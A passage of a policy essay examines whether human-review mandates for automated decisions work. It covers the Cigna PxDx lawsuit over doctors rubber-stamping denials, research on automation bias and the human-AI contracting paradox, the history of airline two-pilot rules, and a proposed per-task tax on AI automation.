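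Everyone agrees that doctors signed off on the denials, but not on what the doctors did before signing. If Cigna is right that the codes are usually enough to decide a claim, the sign-offs alone can't show whether its doctors checked the claims.

### The 2025 ruling and the state of the case

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its doctors, not its software, made the decisions. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. In March 2025 Judge Drozd let two of the three claims go ahead for some of the plaintiffs.

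The surviving ERISA claim rests on Cigna's plan documents, which promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary. Drozd held that the plan's plain language conflicts with Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The other surviving claim, brought under California's unfair competition law, relies on section 1367.01(e). Drozd reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds per request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

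The judge read both the plan and the California statute as requiring a person who actually decides, even though neither contains a word like "meaningful". This is encouraging for anyone drafting a mandate, because if other courts agree, rubber-stamping a denial will count as a violation, provided someone can prove it.

Proving such a case is harder. Drozd dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs because a Cigna medical officer stated that Cigna had never used PxDx to review their bills, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleges that a 2016 letter mentioned PxDx but that he learned what it was only from the 2023 article. Cigna denies sending that letter. Drozd also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

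Abdulhussein Abbas, whose claims had survived the ruling, left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). The remaining plaintiffs are Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, whose claim concerns a vitamin D test. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had questioned at least eight witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The court's scheduling order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

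Cigna used PxDx to identify claims for denial, and its medical directors signed off on the denials. The number of denials, the time spent on each and how much attention the doctors paid have been alleged but not established. No court has found that Cigna broke the law.

Even a victory for the plaintiffs might not deter other insurers. At $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs 5 cents and a five-minute review costs $12.50. An insurer that issues 300,000 denials every two months would therefore save about $22 million a year by using the shorter review. It also keeps the money it would have paid on claims that a careful doctor would have approved. The expected penalty would have to exceed the sum of these savings to make careful review cheaper.

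The plaintiffs want an order to stop the practice and the return of money that Cigna wrongfully gained. Drozd has confirmed only that an order to stop is available under the ERISA claim. Even full repayment is a weak deterrent when detection is uncertain, because a company with a one-in-three chance of having to return its gains still profits on average. If the case goes to trial as scheduled, more than five years will have passed since the 2022 denials.

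### Reviewers who miss errors

A doctor with five minutes per claim could still sign off on everything. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most thorough critique of mandates on this point. It reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and identifies three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Nebraska and Colorado now do for insurers. Fourteen emphasize that an official may overrule the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

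A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest to get around, since any nominal human involvement technically satisfies it. Green's more serious objection is that oversight often fails even when the overseers are free to disagree with the system. People tend to defer to automated systems and stop looking for contrary evidence, which psychologists call *automation bias*. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate.

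When people overrule an algorithm, they often make things worse. Judges in several parts of the US regularly reject algorithmic advice to release defendants before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green still concludes that the vast majority of research shows that people are unreliable overseers.

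Calling for "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this problem. None of the seven documents that do so defines the term, although together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that these conditions either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet. The requirement can then do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty algorithm and shifting the blame for errors onto the low-level employee who signed the decision.

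It is uncertain how much of this applies to insurance. Many of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. A doctor who reviews a denial has a medical record and a written coverage policy, so mistakes should be easier to spot. But an insurer saves money when its doctors agree with a denial, while a judge has no such financial stake in agreeing with an algorithm. Green's evidence is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of oversight, but a weaker reason to think that a doctor who opens the file would miss a wrongful denial.

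The European Union's AI Act tries to specify in more detail what human oversight involves. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. These requirements enable people to disagree with a system but can't ensure that they do. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 14 to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest.

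### The contracting paradox

Even a perfectly rational reviewer, free of automation bias, might not look for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*: the more reliable the AI becomes, the more it costs to pay someone to check it. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

In the model, the AI is sometimes wrong, and a reviewer who makes an effort can catch the error. The employer can't observe the effort and pays according to whether the final answers are right. When the AI is right, the reviewer's effort doesn't change the answer or the pay.

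Suppose a reviewer needs at least $10 to make the effort of checking a file worthwhile, and a check always reveals any error. The employer pays a bonus for every correct decision. A reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus only when the AI is wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate times the bonus is at least $10. The table applies this condition to 1,000 files.

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Total bonuses | Errors caught | Bonuses per error caught |
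| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $100 | $100,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $1 million | 10 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |

The effort itself is worth only $10,000 in every row. Nearly all the money goes to reviewers for decisions the AI would have gotten right without them.

Yin and colleagues show that the required pay grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate under any scheme in which payment rises linearly with the number of correct answers. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but the required pay still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Random spot checks of the reviewer's answers don't help, because a lazy reviewer's answers are also nearly always right.

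The model leaves out professional conscience, and many doctors would check files carefully without a bonus. It also assumes that the employer can't see any effort, which is too pessimistic if software records how long a file stays open. But it adds another reason why a mandate can weaken as AI improves, because keeping a doctor attentive becomes more expensive.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes three ways a rational company might respond to the paradox. It can delay adopting better AI, choose less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures. A human review mandate prohibits the third option, so a company that would have preferred it has a reason to hire people who sign off on the AI's decisions without checking them.

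At an error rate of 0.1%, finding one wrongful denial costs $10,000 in effort. That is worth spending when the denial is for cancer surgery, but not when it is for a vitamin D test. A law that required closer review of expensive or urgent treatments than of routine tests would direct doctors' attention to where it does the most good.

### Remedies for rubber-stamp review

Lawmakers could require a minimum time per review. Colorado's law has no such requirement, and the American Medical Association's summaries of the four laws from 2025 mention none. A minimum would waste time on denials that really are obvious, and a reviewer could evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. But most of the savings from rubber-stamping come from the doctor's time. If a rubber-stamped review had to last as long as a real one, it would cost the insurer almost as much, and the only remaining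 gain would come from denials that a careful doctor would have reversed.

A regulator could enforce a minimum review time by checking payroll records, without reading case files. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials require 25,000 hours of doctors' time. If the insurer paid doctors for only a few hundred hours of review, it is not complying. This test can't show that the reviews were good, but it would expose the practice alleged against Cigna within weeks instead of years.

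Audit logs make such comparisons easier, and Colorado requires them. An insurer's AI system must keep logs and other records that demonstrate compliance, and the insurer must tell the state at which points it uses AI and how qualified its reviewers are. However, the law doesn't explicitly require the records that would help an inspector most, such as how long a reviewer had a file open, which documents they read and how often they disagreed with the AI. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect insurers' AI tools, which could serve the same purpose if the commissioner uses the power.

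Maryland relies on quarterly reports in which insurers tell the state whether they used AI or other software in making denials. These reports show how common the tools are, but not whether anyone oversees them. Denial rates wouldn't show this either, because an insurer can deny few claims and still deny them carelessly. The share of denials that patients overturn on appeal is more informative, but if only 0.2% of patients appeal, it reflects a tiny and unrepresentative group. A state could get a better measure by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

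Planted test cases address the paradox. Yin and colleagues propose mixing in a small share of tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus to reviewers who notice. Suppose 2% of the files in the earlier example are planted and reviewers earn $500 for each one they catch. The expected reward for checking a file is then $10, equal to the cost of the effort. The bonuses cost $10,000 per 1,000 files whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

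Planting test cases works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Someone also has to write convincing cases with known answers and keep them from affecting real patients. An insurer that profits from denials has little reason to do this, so the state would probably have to submit the test claims itself. Colorado requires insurers to periodically review how well their AI systems perform, but not how well the people checking those systems do. None of the six laws, as quoted or summarized here, requires planted cases. Yin and colleagues present the method for delegated tasks in general and apply it to data labeling.

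Another option is to make reviewers personally liable for wrongful denials. Penalizing missed errors avoids paying bonuses for thousands of correct decisions, but the penalty has to be enormous if few errors are discovered. In the earlier example, with an AI error rate of 1%, a fine of $1,000 per missed error is enough if every error is discovered. If only 0.2% are, the fine has to be $500,000, which few reviewers could pay or would risk. Personal liability also has the defect Green warns about, because the company sets the pace of work and the reviewer takes the blame. Colorado's legislature declares that clinicians should be accountable for these decisions, but its law creates no penalty for an individual reviewer. Holding the insurer liable makes more sense, since it can afford larger penalties and decides how much time its doctors get.

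It is unclear whether any of these measures reduces wrongful denials. The American Medical Association describes what the 2025 laws require but reports no measured effects, and Colorado's law is not yet in force. Compliance is also harder to check than under a cockpit staffing law, where a regulator can count the pilots, because the regulator has to find out whether the clinician actually thought about the decision.

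Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency could adopt an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. For insurers, this would mean testing a company's doctors on files with known errors before the company could use AI in denials. If the doctors missed most of the errors, the insurer would have to improve the process or do without the software. This would give insurers a financial reason to make oversight work, and the state wouldn't have to catch sham reviews.

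## The rule of two pilots in every airliner cockpit

Every airliner must carry a second pilot, and it is easy to see whether one is there, unlike whether an insurance review was careful. Airlines would save money with fewer pilots, and an autopilot already flies most of a typical trip, yet airlines don't secretly fly with one pilot. Crews have shrunk over the past 80 years, but this happened openly, as regulators accepted that new equipment could do the work.

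### Who sets the crew, and what a pilot costs

Crew rules come in three layers. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards that its member states write into national law. Regulators then set a minimum crew for airlines. In the European Union, commercial flights need two pilots if the aircraft has more than nine passenger seats or is a turbojet (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). Finally, before selling a new airliner, a manufacturer has to show that the crew it proposes can handle the workload. To fly with one pilot, an airline would therefore need both an aircraft certified for one pilot and a different operating rule.

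Rutten and colleagues list crew pay among an airline's costs but don't estimate the second pilot's share. Suppose, for illustration, that an airliner costs $8,000 an hour to run and the second pilot costs $300 an hour in pay, benefits and training, or just under 4% of the total. Airlines typically keep only a few cents of profit from each dollar of revenue, so an airline that could drop the second pilot while its rivals couldn't might roughly double its profit. As with the mandates for insurers, no airline can gain this advantage because the rule covers them all.

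Cheating doesn't pay either. To fake a second pilot, an airline would have to pay someone to sit in the seat, so the disguise (*e* in the evasion condition) costs nearly as much as compliance (*c*), unless that person is unqualified. Cabin crew, ground staff and the remaining pilot would all notice an empty seat. An airline caught cheating could lose its license to operate. If that costs it a year's revenue, even a 4% yearly chance of getting caught outweighs the savings.

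### From five people to two

On long ocean crossings in the 1940s, an airliner might have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better voice radio removed the need for someone who could send Morse code, and navigation computers later replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines and other systems, stayed longer, partly because a US rule protected the job.

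*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) covers the history of the two-pilot rule. In 1931, US regulations required a copilot only on aircraft that carried at least 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds, and few aircraft met either threshold. In 1948, after a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft, regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft with a certified takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The first American jet airliners, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, therefore had three people in the cockpit.

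Weight is easy to check but says little about how busy the crew is. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 two years later. (Air Line Pilot (2022), a magazine of the US pilots' union, states instead that Boeing required three people on the first 737s.)

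Pilots' unions then tried to keep the third person by contract. In 1970 federal arbitrators ruled that United Airlines had to fly its 737s with three, and the decision influenced Western, Wien and Frontier to do the same. But Aloha Airlines won the right to fly with two in 1971, and Frontier's pilots gave up the third position in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and the settlement two years later allowed the cut, leaving only United and Western with three. United kept the third person until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

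These contracts had the same weakness as the voluntary pacts discussed earlier. The 1948 rule made every US airline that flew a heavy aircraft pay for an engineer, but a contract bound only one airline while its rivals flew the same 737 with a crew of two. Two-person crews could spread without any airline going bankrupt, because managers saw what their competitors saved and pressed for the same terms.

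### The 1981 task force

In 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), an agreement to appoint a task force averted a walkout. The task force's three members were McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Drinkwater, a NASA pilot; and Leaf, an Air Force general.

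The unions argued that a third person helps spot other aircraft, catches the pilots' mistakes, shields them from distractions and can help if one of them falls ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation left the engineer with too little to do, and that a bored engineer distracts the pilots. The task force compared the accident records of US scheduled passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

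| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. Three-person crews did better in the bottom row, so the comparison depends heavily on the measure used. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable.

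They also looked for signs that the third crew member made a difference. In a study of approach and landing accidents, the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation from the flight profile in only 2 of 12 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study left out approaches where a warning prevented an accident. In reports of near collisions where a three-person crew noticed the other aircraft in time, the third crew member saw it first in 37% of cases. Three equally watchful people would each see it first a third of the time, so the engineers were evidently looking out of the window. The figure doesn't show how often two pilots would have missed the other aircraft altogether.

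The task force found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and concluded that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 to be safe with two pilots as well, provided they passed certification. Flight engineers then disappeared from airline cockpits as airlines retired their older jets.

This reasoning had gaps. Only 74 of the 230 accidents involved the crew, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a third person. The manufacturer had also measured workload mainly by counting and timing visible tasks, which it conceded left out mental effort. But two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so any large danger would probably have shown up.

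### An exemption for small jets

In a more recent case, permission to fly with fewer people depended on a pilot's training, which an inspector can't see. Some Cessna Citation business jets require two pilots, but for about 40 years the FAA allowed specially trained pilots to fly them alone. The exemption covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

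The FAA withdrew the exemption in September 2026, citing "widespread noncompliance" with its training conditions. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that investigators found improper training and incomplete and falsified records, and that 13 of 14 training providers had exemptions denied or rescinded. Citations flown by one pilot had twice the accident rate of those flown by two. Some of that gap may reflect who chooses to fly alone, not only the lack of a second pilot.

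Operators had no need to hide the empty seat, because the exemption made it legal. The cheating was in the training, where a false record looks much like a true one. The FAA may still restore single-pilot flying by other means. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that in October the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring alternatives, including a new kind of certification for the aircraft.

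### Flying alone while the other pilot sleeps

The pressure to cut airliner crews further comes mainly from manufacturers, which approached the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two ideas. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In *single-pilot operations*, which might come later, one pilot would do the whole flight. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) reports that passenger and cargo airlines are also investigating reduced crews.

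Single-pilot cruise would save money mostly on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Rutten and colleagues expect its economic effect to be "quite limited". They assume the legal limits on pilots' flight time will stay as they are, which rules out most of the savings. If regulators relaxed the limits, airlines would have a much stronger reason to adopt single-pilot cruise.

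The EU study examined whether cruising with one pilot could be as safe as cruising with two. Researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed European pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, with solo shifts of about two and a half hours.

The sleeping pilot turned out to be a poor backup. People think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the concept includes a recovery period before the sleeper takes part in decisions. In one experiment, most participants found the recovery period hard to stick to when something had gone wrong. Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper would have to wake and put on a mask within that time.

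Nobody would be watching the pilot who stays awake, either. In an older experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a fellow pilot in detecting all the kinds of impairment. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but many cargo flights have none. In one simulator experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Healthy pilots also need a toilet break about every two hours.

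A lone pilot has nobody to catch mistakes. One participant handling a medical emergency in the cabin made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back.

Some results were more favorable to the idea. Pilots rated their workload while flying alone as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted solo shift. But in that test, the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems they plan to install, so the study can't show that a future cockpit would fail.

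EASA concluded that equal safety with smaller crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits. It now wants evidence that new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. The agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). As a result, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay in research for years (Dubois, *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*).

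This review ended differently from the one in 1981 largely because the burden of proof fell on the other side. The third crew member could be dropped in 1981 because McLucas and colleagues found no proof that a third person made flying safer, whereas the second pilot stays because the EU study found no proof that one pilot is as safe as two. The difference is defensible, because two-person jets had a long safety record by 1981 and no airline has a comparable record with single-pilot cruise. Still, whoever decides which side has to prove its case can largely decide the outcome.

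Pilots' unions oppose both ideas. ALPA argues that two pilots sitting side by side coordinate constantly, even through nods and gestures, and watch each other for errors. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) warns that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign on behalf of cabin crew, controllers and other aviation workers. Sara Nelson, the head of its aviation section, calls the proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have jobs to protect, but the EU study supports their points about cross-checking and incapacitation.

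The two-pilot rule still stands at the end of 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving toward specific requirements for AI in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore end up delegating more decisions to software while both stay in the cockpit.

### A person in the seat

In October 2009 a Northwest Airlines flight overshot Minneapolis by more than 100 miles because both pilots were busy with their laptops. The flight complied with the two-pilot rule throughout. European guidance even lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. In the EU survey, many pilots reported that they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

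A pilot who is awake may still be unable to take over. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. Two qualified copilots were at the controls, but one held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The accident shows that having two licensed pilots in the cockpit doesn't guarantee a working backup, though a single case can't establish how much skill pilots in general lose by relying on automation.

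More automation doesn't necessarily help a crew perform better, either. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* compared airline pilots in simulators of the older DC-9-30 and the more automated MD-88, a descendant of the DC-9-80. The differences were generally small, but the MD-88 crews did no better on any criterion.

A staffing rule can thus guarantee that a person is present, but not that the person decides. Pilots exercise judgment largely for other reasons. They risk dying in a crash, while a doctor who signs insurance denials has no such stake. They also have to handle simulated failures in regular tests, much like the planted cases that Yin and colleagues propose for testing reviewers of AI decisions.

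A law requiring an employee to sit beside every AI system that approves loans would be nearly as easy to enforce as the cockpit rule. The employee could still approve whatever the system proposed, but the rule, like a minimum review time, would weaken one motive for rubber-stamping, unless the firm could give the same person ten times as many decisions. An airline can't do that with a pilot, who can sit in only one cockpit at a time.

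## A tax on each automated task

The two-pilot rule sets how many people an airline puts in the cockpit. A tax would leave staffing to the firm but make replacing people more expensive. When a firm's activity harms others, economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge on each unit of the activity equal to the harm that unit causes them. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (first circulated in March 2026, revised in June), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose such a tax on every task that a firm moves from a worker to AI.

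In the model, the harm from automation is lost sales. People who lose their jobs to AI spend less, and most of that spending would have gone to other firms. The model leaves out human control over AI, so it can't show whether the tax would protect oversight.

### Seven firms that share their customers

Suppose an industry has seven identical firms, and workers initially do every task at a wage of 1 per task. AI can do a task for 0.30, which saves the firm *s* = 0.70. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate. Integrating the next task costs *kα*, where *α* is the share of tasks already automated and *k* is 1 here. A firm that has automated half of its tasks therefore pays 0.50 to integrate the next one, and a firm that has automated 80% pays 0.80.

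Each automated task displaces one worker. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or government support, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of the lost wage. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on these products.

The seven firms (*N* = 7) split all sales equally, so the firm that automates a task loses 0.05 in sales and its rivals lose the other 0.30. The firm keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own lost sales and the cost of integration:

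*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = 0.65

If the seven firms chose a common automation rate to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and automate (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, or 35%, of their tasks. The table applies the model's formulas to firms with 100 tasks each. It measures a firm's gain against an industry with no automation, with amounts in units of one worker's wage.

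| Tasks automated | Gain per firm | Workers' income per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 35% at every firm | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65% at every firm | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| 65% at one firm, 35% at the other six | 10.6 for the one, 4.6 for the others | 72.5 on average |

Owners and workers are both better off when firms automate 35% of tasks than when they automate 65%. But each firm does best at 65% whatever the others do, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Firms can therefore end up at 65% even if they foresee the outcome perfectly. More competition leads to more automation, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own layoffs. A monopolist would stop at 35%, while firms in an industry with very many competitors would automate almost 70%.

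The correcting tax charges each firm for the losses its automation causes rivals, which are *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.30 per task. Once a firm has automated 35% of its tasks, automating the next one saves 0.70 and costs 0.30 in tax, 0.05 in lost sales and 0.35 in integration, so the firm stops there. The tax doubles the price of having AI do a task, from 0.3 to 0.6.

The tax can help even if it isn't set exactly right. A tax of 0.15 would reduce automation to 50% and recover three-quarters of the profit firms lose by automating too much. But a tax of 0.60 would reduce automation to 5%, and firms would lose as much profit as they do with no tax.

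The firms benefit only if they get the money back. At 35%, each pays 10.5 in tax per 100 tasks, which is more than the 4.5 it gains from the others' restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that an equal refund to every firm, regardless of how much it automates, would fix this. They prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, which would give firms a reason to oppose the tax.

### Pacts, profit taxes and basic income

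The firms could try to agree among themselves to automate only 35% of tasks. Suppose four of the seven sign a pact and choose the automation rate that maximizes their combined profit. They count only their own four-sevenths of the lost sales, or 0.20 per task, so they stop at 50%. The other three stay at 65%.

Each member then gains 2.8 per 100 tasks under the model's profit formula, compared with 1.6 without the pact. Each outsider gains 4.6 without giving up anything. A member who leaves gains 3.1, even if the remaining three respond by automating more. This pact, unlike the one in the earlier replicator example, makes its members richer than they would be without it, but they still fall behind the firms that didn't sign. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily verify how much their rivals automate, and a broken promise is hard to punish because automation is expensive to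 reverse.

A tax on profits fails for a different reason. Suppose a firm has automated half of its tasks. Automating the next one saves 0.70 but costs 0.50 in integration and 0.05 in lost sales, for a gain of 0.15. If the government takes 40% of profits, the firm keeps 0.09 and still automates the task. The tax also doesn't change where the firm stops, because the gain still reaches zero when 65% of tasks are automated. A tax of 0.30 per automated task would turn the gain of 0.15 into a loss of 0.15.

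A basic income also leaves the rate unchanged in the model. Everyone receives the same payment whether they have a job or not, so it adds the same amount to sales however much any firm automates. It can increase automation slightly by making the industry more profitable and attracting new firms. With 14 firms instead of seven, the rate would be 67.5%.

| Measure | Share of tasks automated |
| --- | --- |
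| None | 65% |
| Profit tax at any rate below 100% | 65% |
| Basic income, with the same number of firms | 65% |
| Firms give all profits to workers | 61% |
| Pact of four firms | 50% for members, 65% for the rest |
| Tax of 0.30 per task | 35% |

Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the result on basic income follows directly from how the model defines it. He argues that a guaranteed income would let people retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job, and so recover more than 30% of their lost wages. The model itself implies that this would shrink the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result is not a verdict on every kind of basic income.

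Santens is right about this, but the point doesn't help anyone who wants to keep people in charge. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, automation would do less damage, because each automated task would cost the industry only 0.20 in sales. But firms would also automate slightly more. The automation rate they choose would rise from 65% to 67%, and the best common rate would rise from 35% to 50%. The same applies to retraining programs.

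### Firms that adapt instead of calculating

The firms in this model know their costs and calculate the best response. Selection doesn't require them to know anything, but it leads to a slightly different outcome. Lost sales hurt all seven firms equally, so they don't affect which firm grows faster. That depends on the saving minus the cost of integration, which is greatest when a firm automates *s*/*k*, or 70%, of its tasks. Selection therefore favors firms that ignore even their own share of the lost sales. To bring such firms down to 35%, the tax has to equal the whole loss of 0.35. A tax of 0.30 would bring them down only to 40%.

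The same kind of tax, with a small adjustment, works on both firms that calculate and firms that merely survive. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) recounts how the economist William Sandholm proved a much more general version of this in 2002 and 2005. Sandholm studied traffic, where every driver slows down the others. The planner charges each driver for the delay they currently cause everyone else and updates the toll as traffic changes. Drivers don't have to predict anything. They only need to drift toward routes that have become better for them, and traffic then settles into the best overall pattern from any starting point.

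This works because the toll turns the drivers' choices into a *potential game*, in which any switch to a route that is better for the driver also raises total welfare. In Sandholm's setting, welfare has a single peak, so drivers who keep making such switches must reach it.

Sandholm's result requires all drivers to value their time equally. Fujishima examined what happens when they don't and found two problems. The first is that a planner who can only count cars doesn't know which toll to charge. Suppose an extra car on a busy road delays other drivers by a total of one hour. The right toll is $10 if those drivers value an hour at $10, and $40 if they value it at $40.

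The other problem remains even if the planner knows exactly who is on each road. When drivers differ, total welfare no longer has a single peak, so traffic can settle into a pattern that isn't the best one even if everyone is charged the exact cost they currently impose.

Fujishima also offers a partial solution, in which the planner works out the best traffic pattern in advance and sets tolls as if each road already had the mix of drivers it would have under that pattern. These tolls are wrong at first but become correct as traffic approaches the optimum. Under replicator dynamics, this reliably leads to the best pattern in a simple network with two groups of drivers. A planner who sees only totals can therefore succeed, but has to know in advance how many drivers of each kind there are and how much each kind values its time.

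Differences among actors don't always cause instability. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (Zusai, 2019) proved that in potential games, populations with any mix of types return to a peak of the potential function after a small disturbance. This holds for many ways people might adjust their behavior. It doesn't guarantee that a population starting far from the highest peak will reach it.

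In the seven-firm example, a fixed tax is enough because each automated task does the same harm however many others there are. But the harm is proportional to the lost wage, so automating a job that pays twice as much calls for a tax of 0.60. A regulator who knows only how many tasks an industry has automated faces the same problem as the planner counting cars. Fujishima's solution would be difficult to apply here because nobody knows the best pattern of automation.

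### Does the lost demand disappear?

The most serious objection to the tax is that the money a firm saves on wages by automating remains in the economy. The firm's owners have more to spend or invest. If they save it, interest rates tend to fall until someone else borrows the money and spends it. Other industries then gain what the automating industry loses. The June version of *The AI Layoff Trap* accepts that a corrective tax would have no justification in an economy without frictions.

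Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall much further, or if displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. They also doubt that mass-market firms can switch to serving the rich quickly enough to recover their sales. But their model covers one industry and one period and has no interest rate, so they argue for this part of their case without deriving it from the model.

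In the example, the tax stops each firm from automating 30 of its 100 tasks. The firm would have saved 21 in wages on these tasks and spent 15 on integration, so the economy gives up 6. In return, the industry keeps 10.5 in sales. The tax is worthwhile if those sales would otherwise have disappeared, but it wastes 6 for no gain if the spending would have moved to other industries. It breaks even when about 57% of the sales would have disappeared.

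The model also leaves out buyers' savings, though it counts firms' lower revenue as a loss. Each firm always sells its whole output, so when demand falls, the price falls and buyers pay less for the same goods. Workers are still worse off overall, because their income falls by a larger percentage than the price.

There is little sign of the problem yet, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are identifying a vulnerability rather than diagnosing a crisis. They report that US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and explicitly attributed about 55,000 of them, roughly 5%, to AI. They argue that the evidence to look for is mass layoffs accompanied by falling profits, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits.

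*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models automation's effects on the whole economy, including saving and investment. In its pessimistic scenario, automation leaves low-skilled workers with less income, and the economy with less consumption and capital, than they would have without it. But positive effects on demand offset most of the exposed workers' loss. With the same amount of automation, consumption and output are substantially higher if displaced workers tend to move into more skilled jobs rather than less skilled ones. This suggests that what happens to displaced workers may matter more than how many tasks firms automate.

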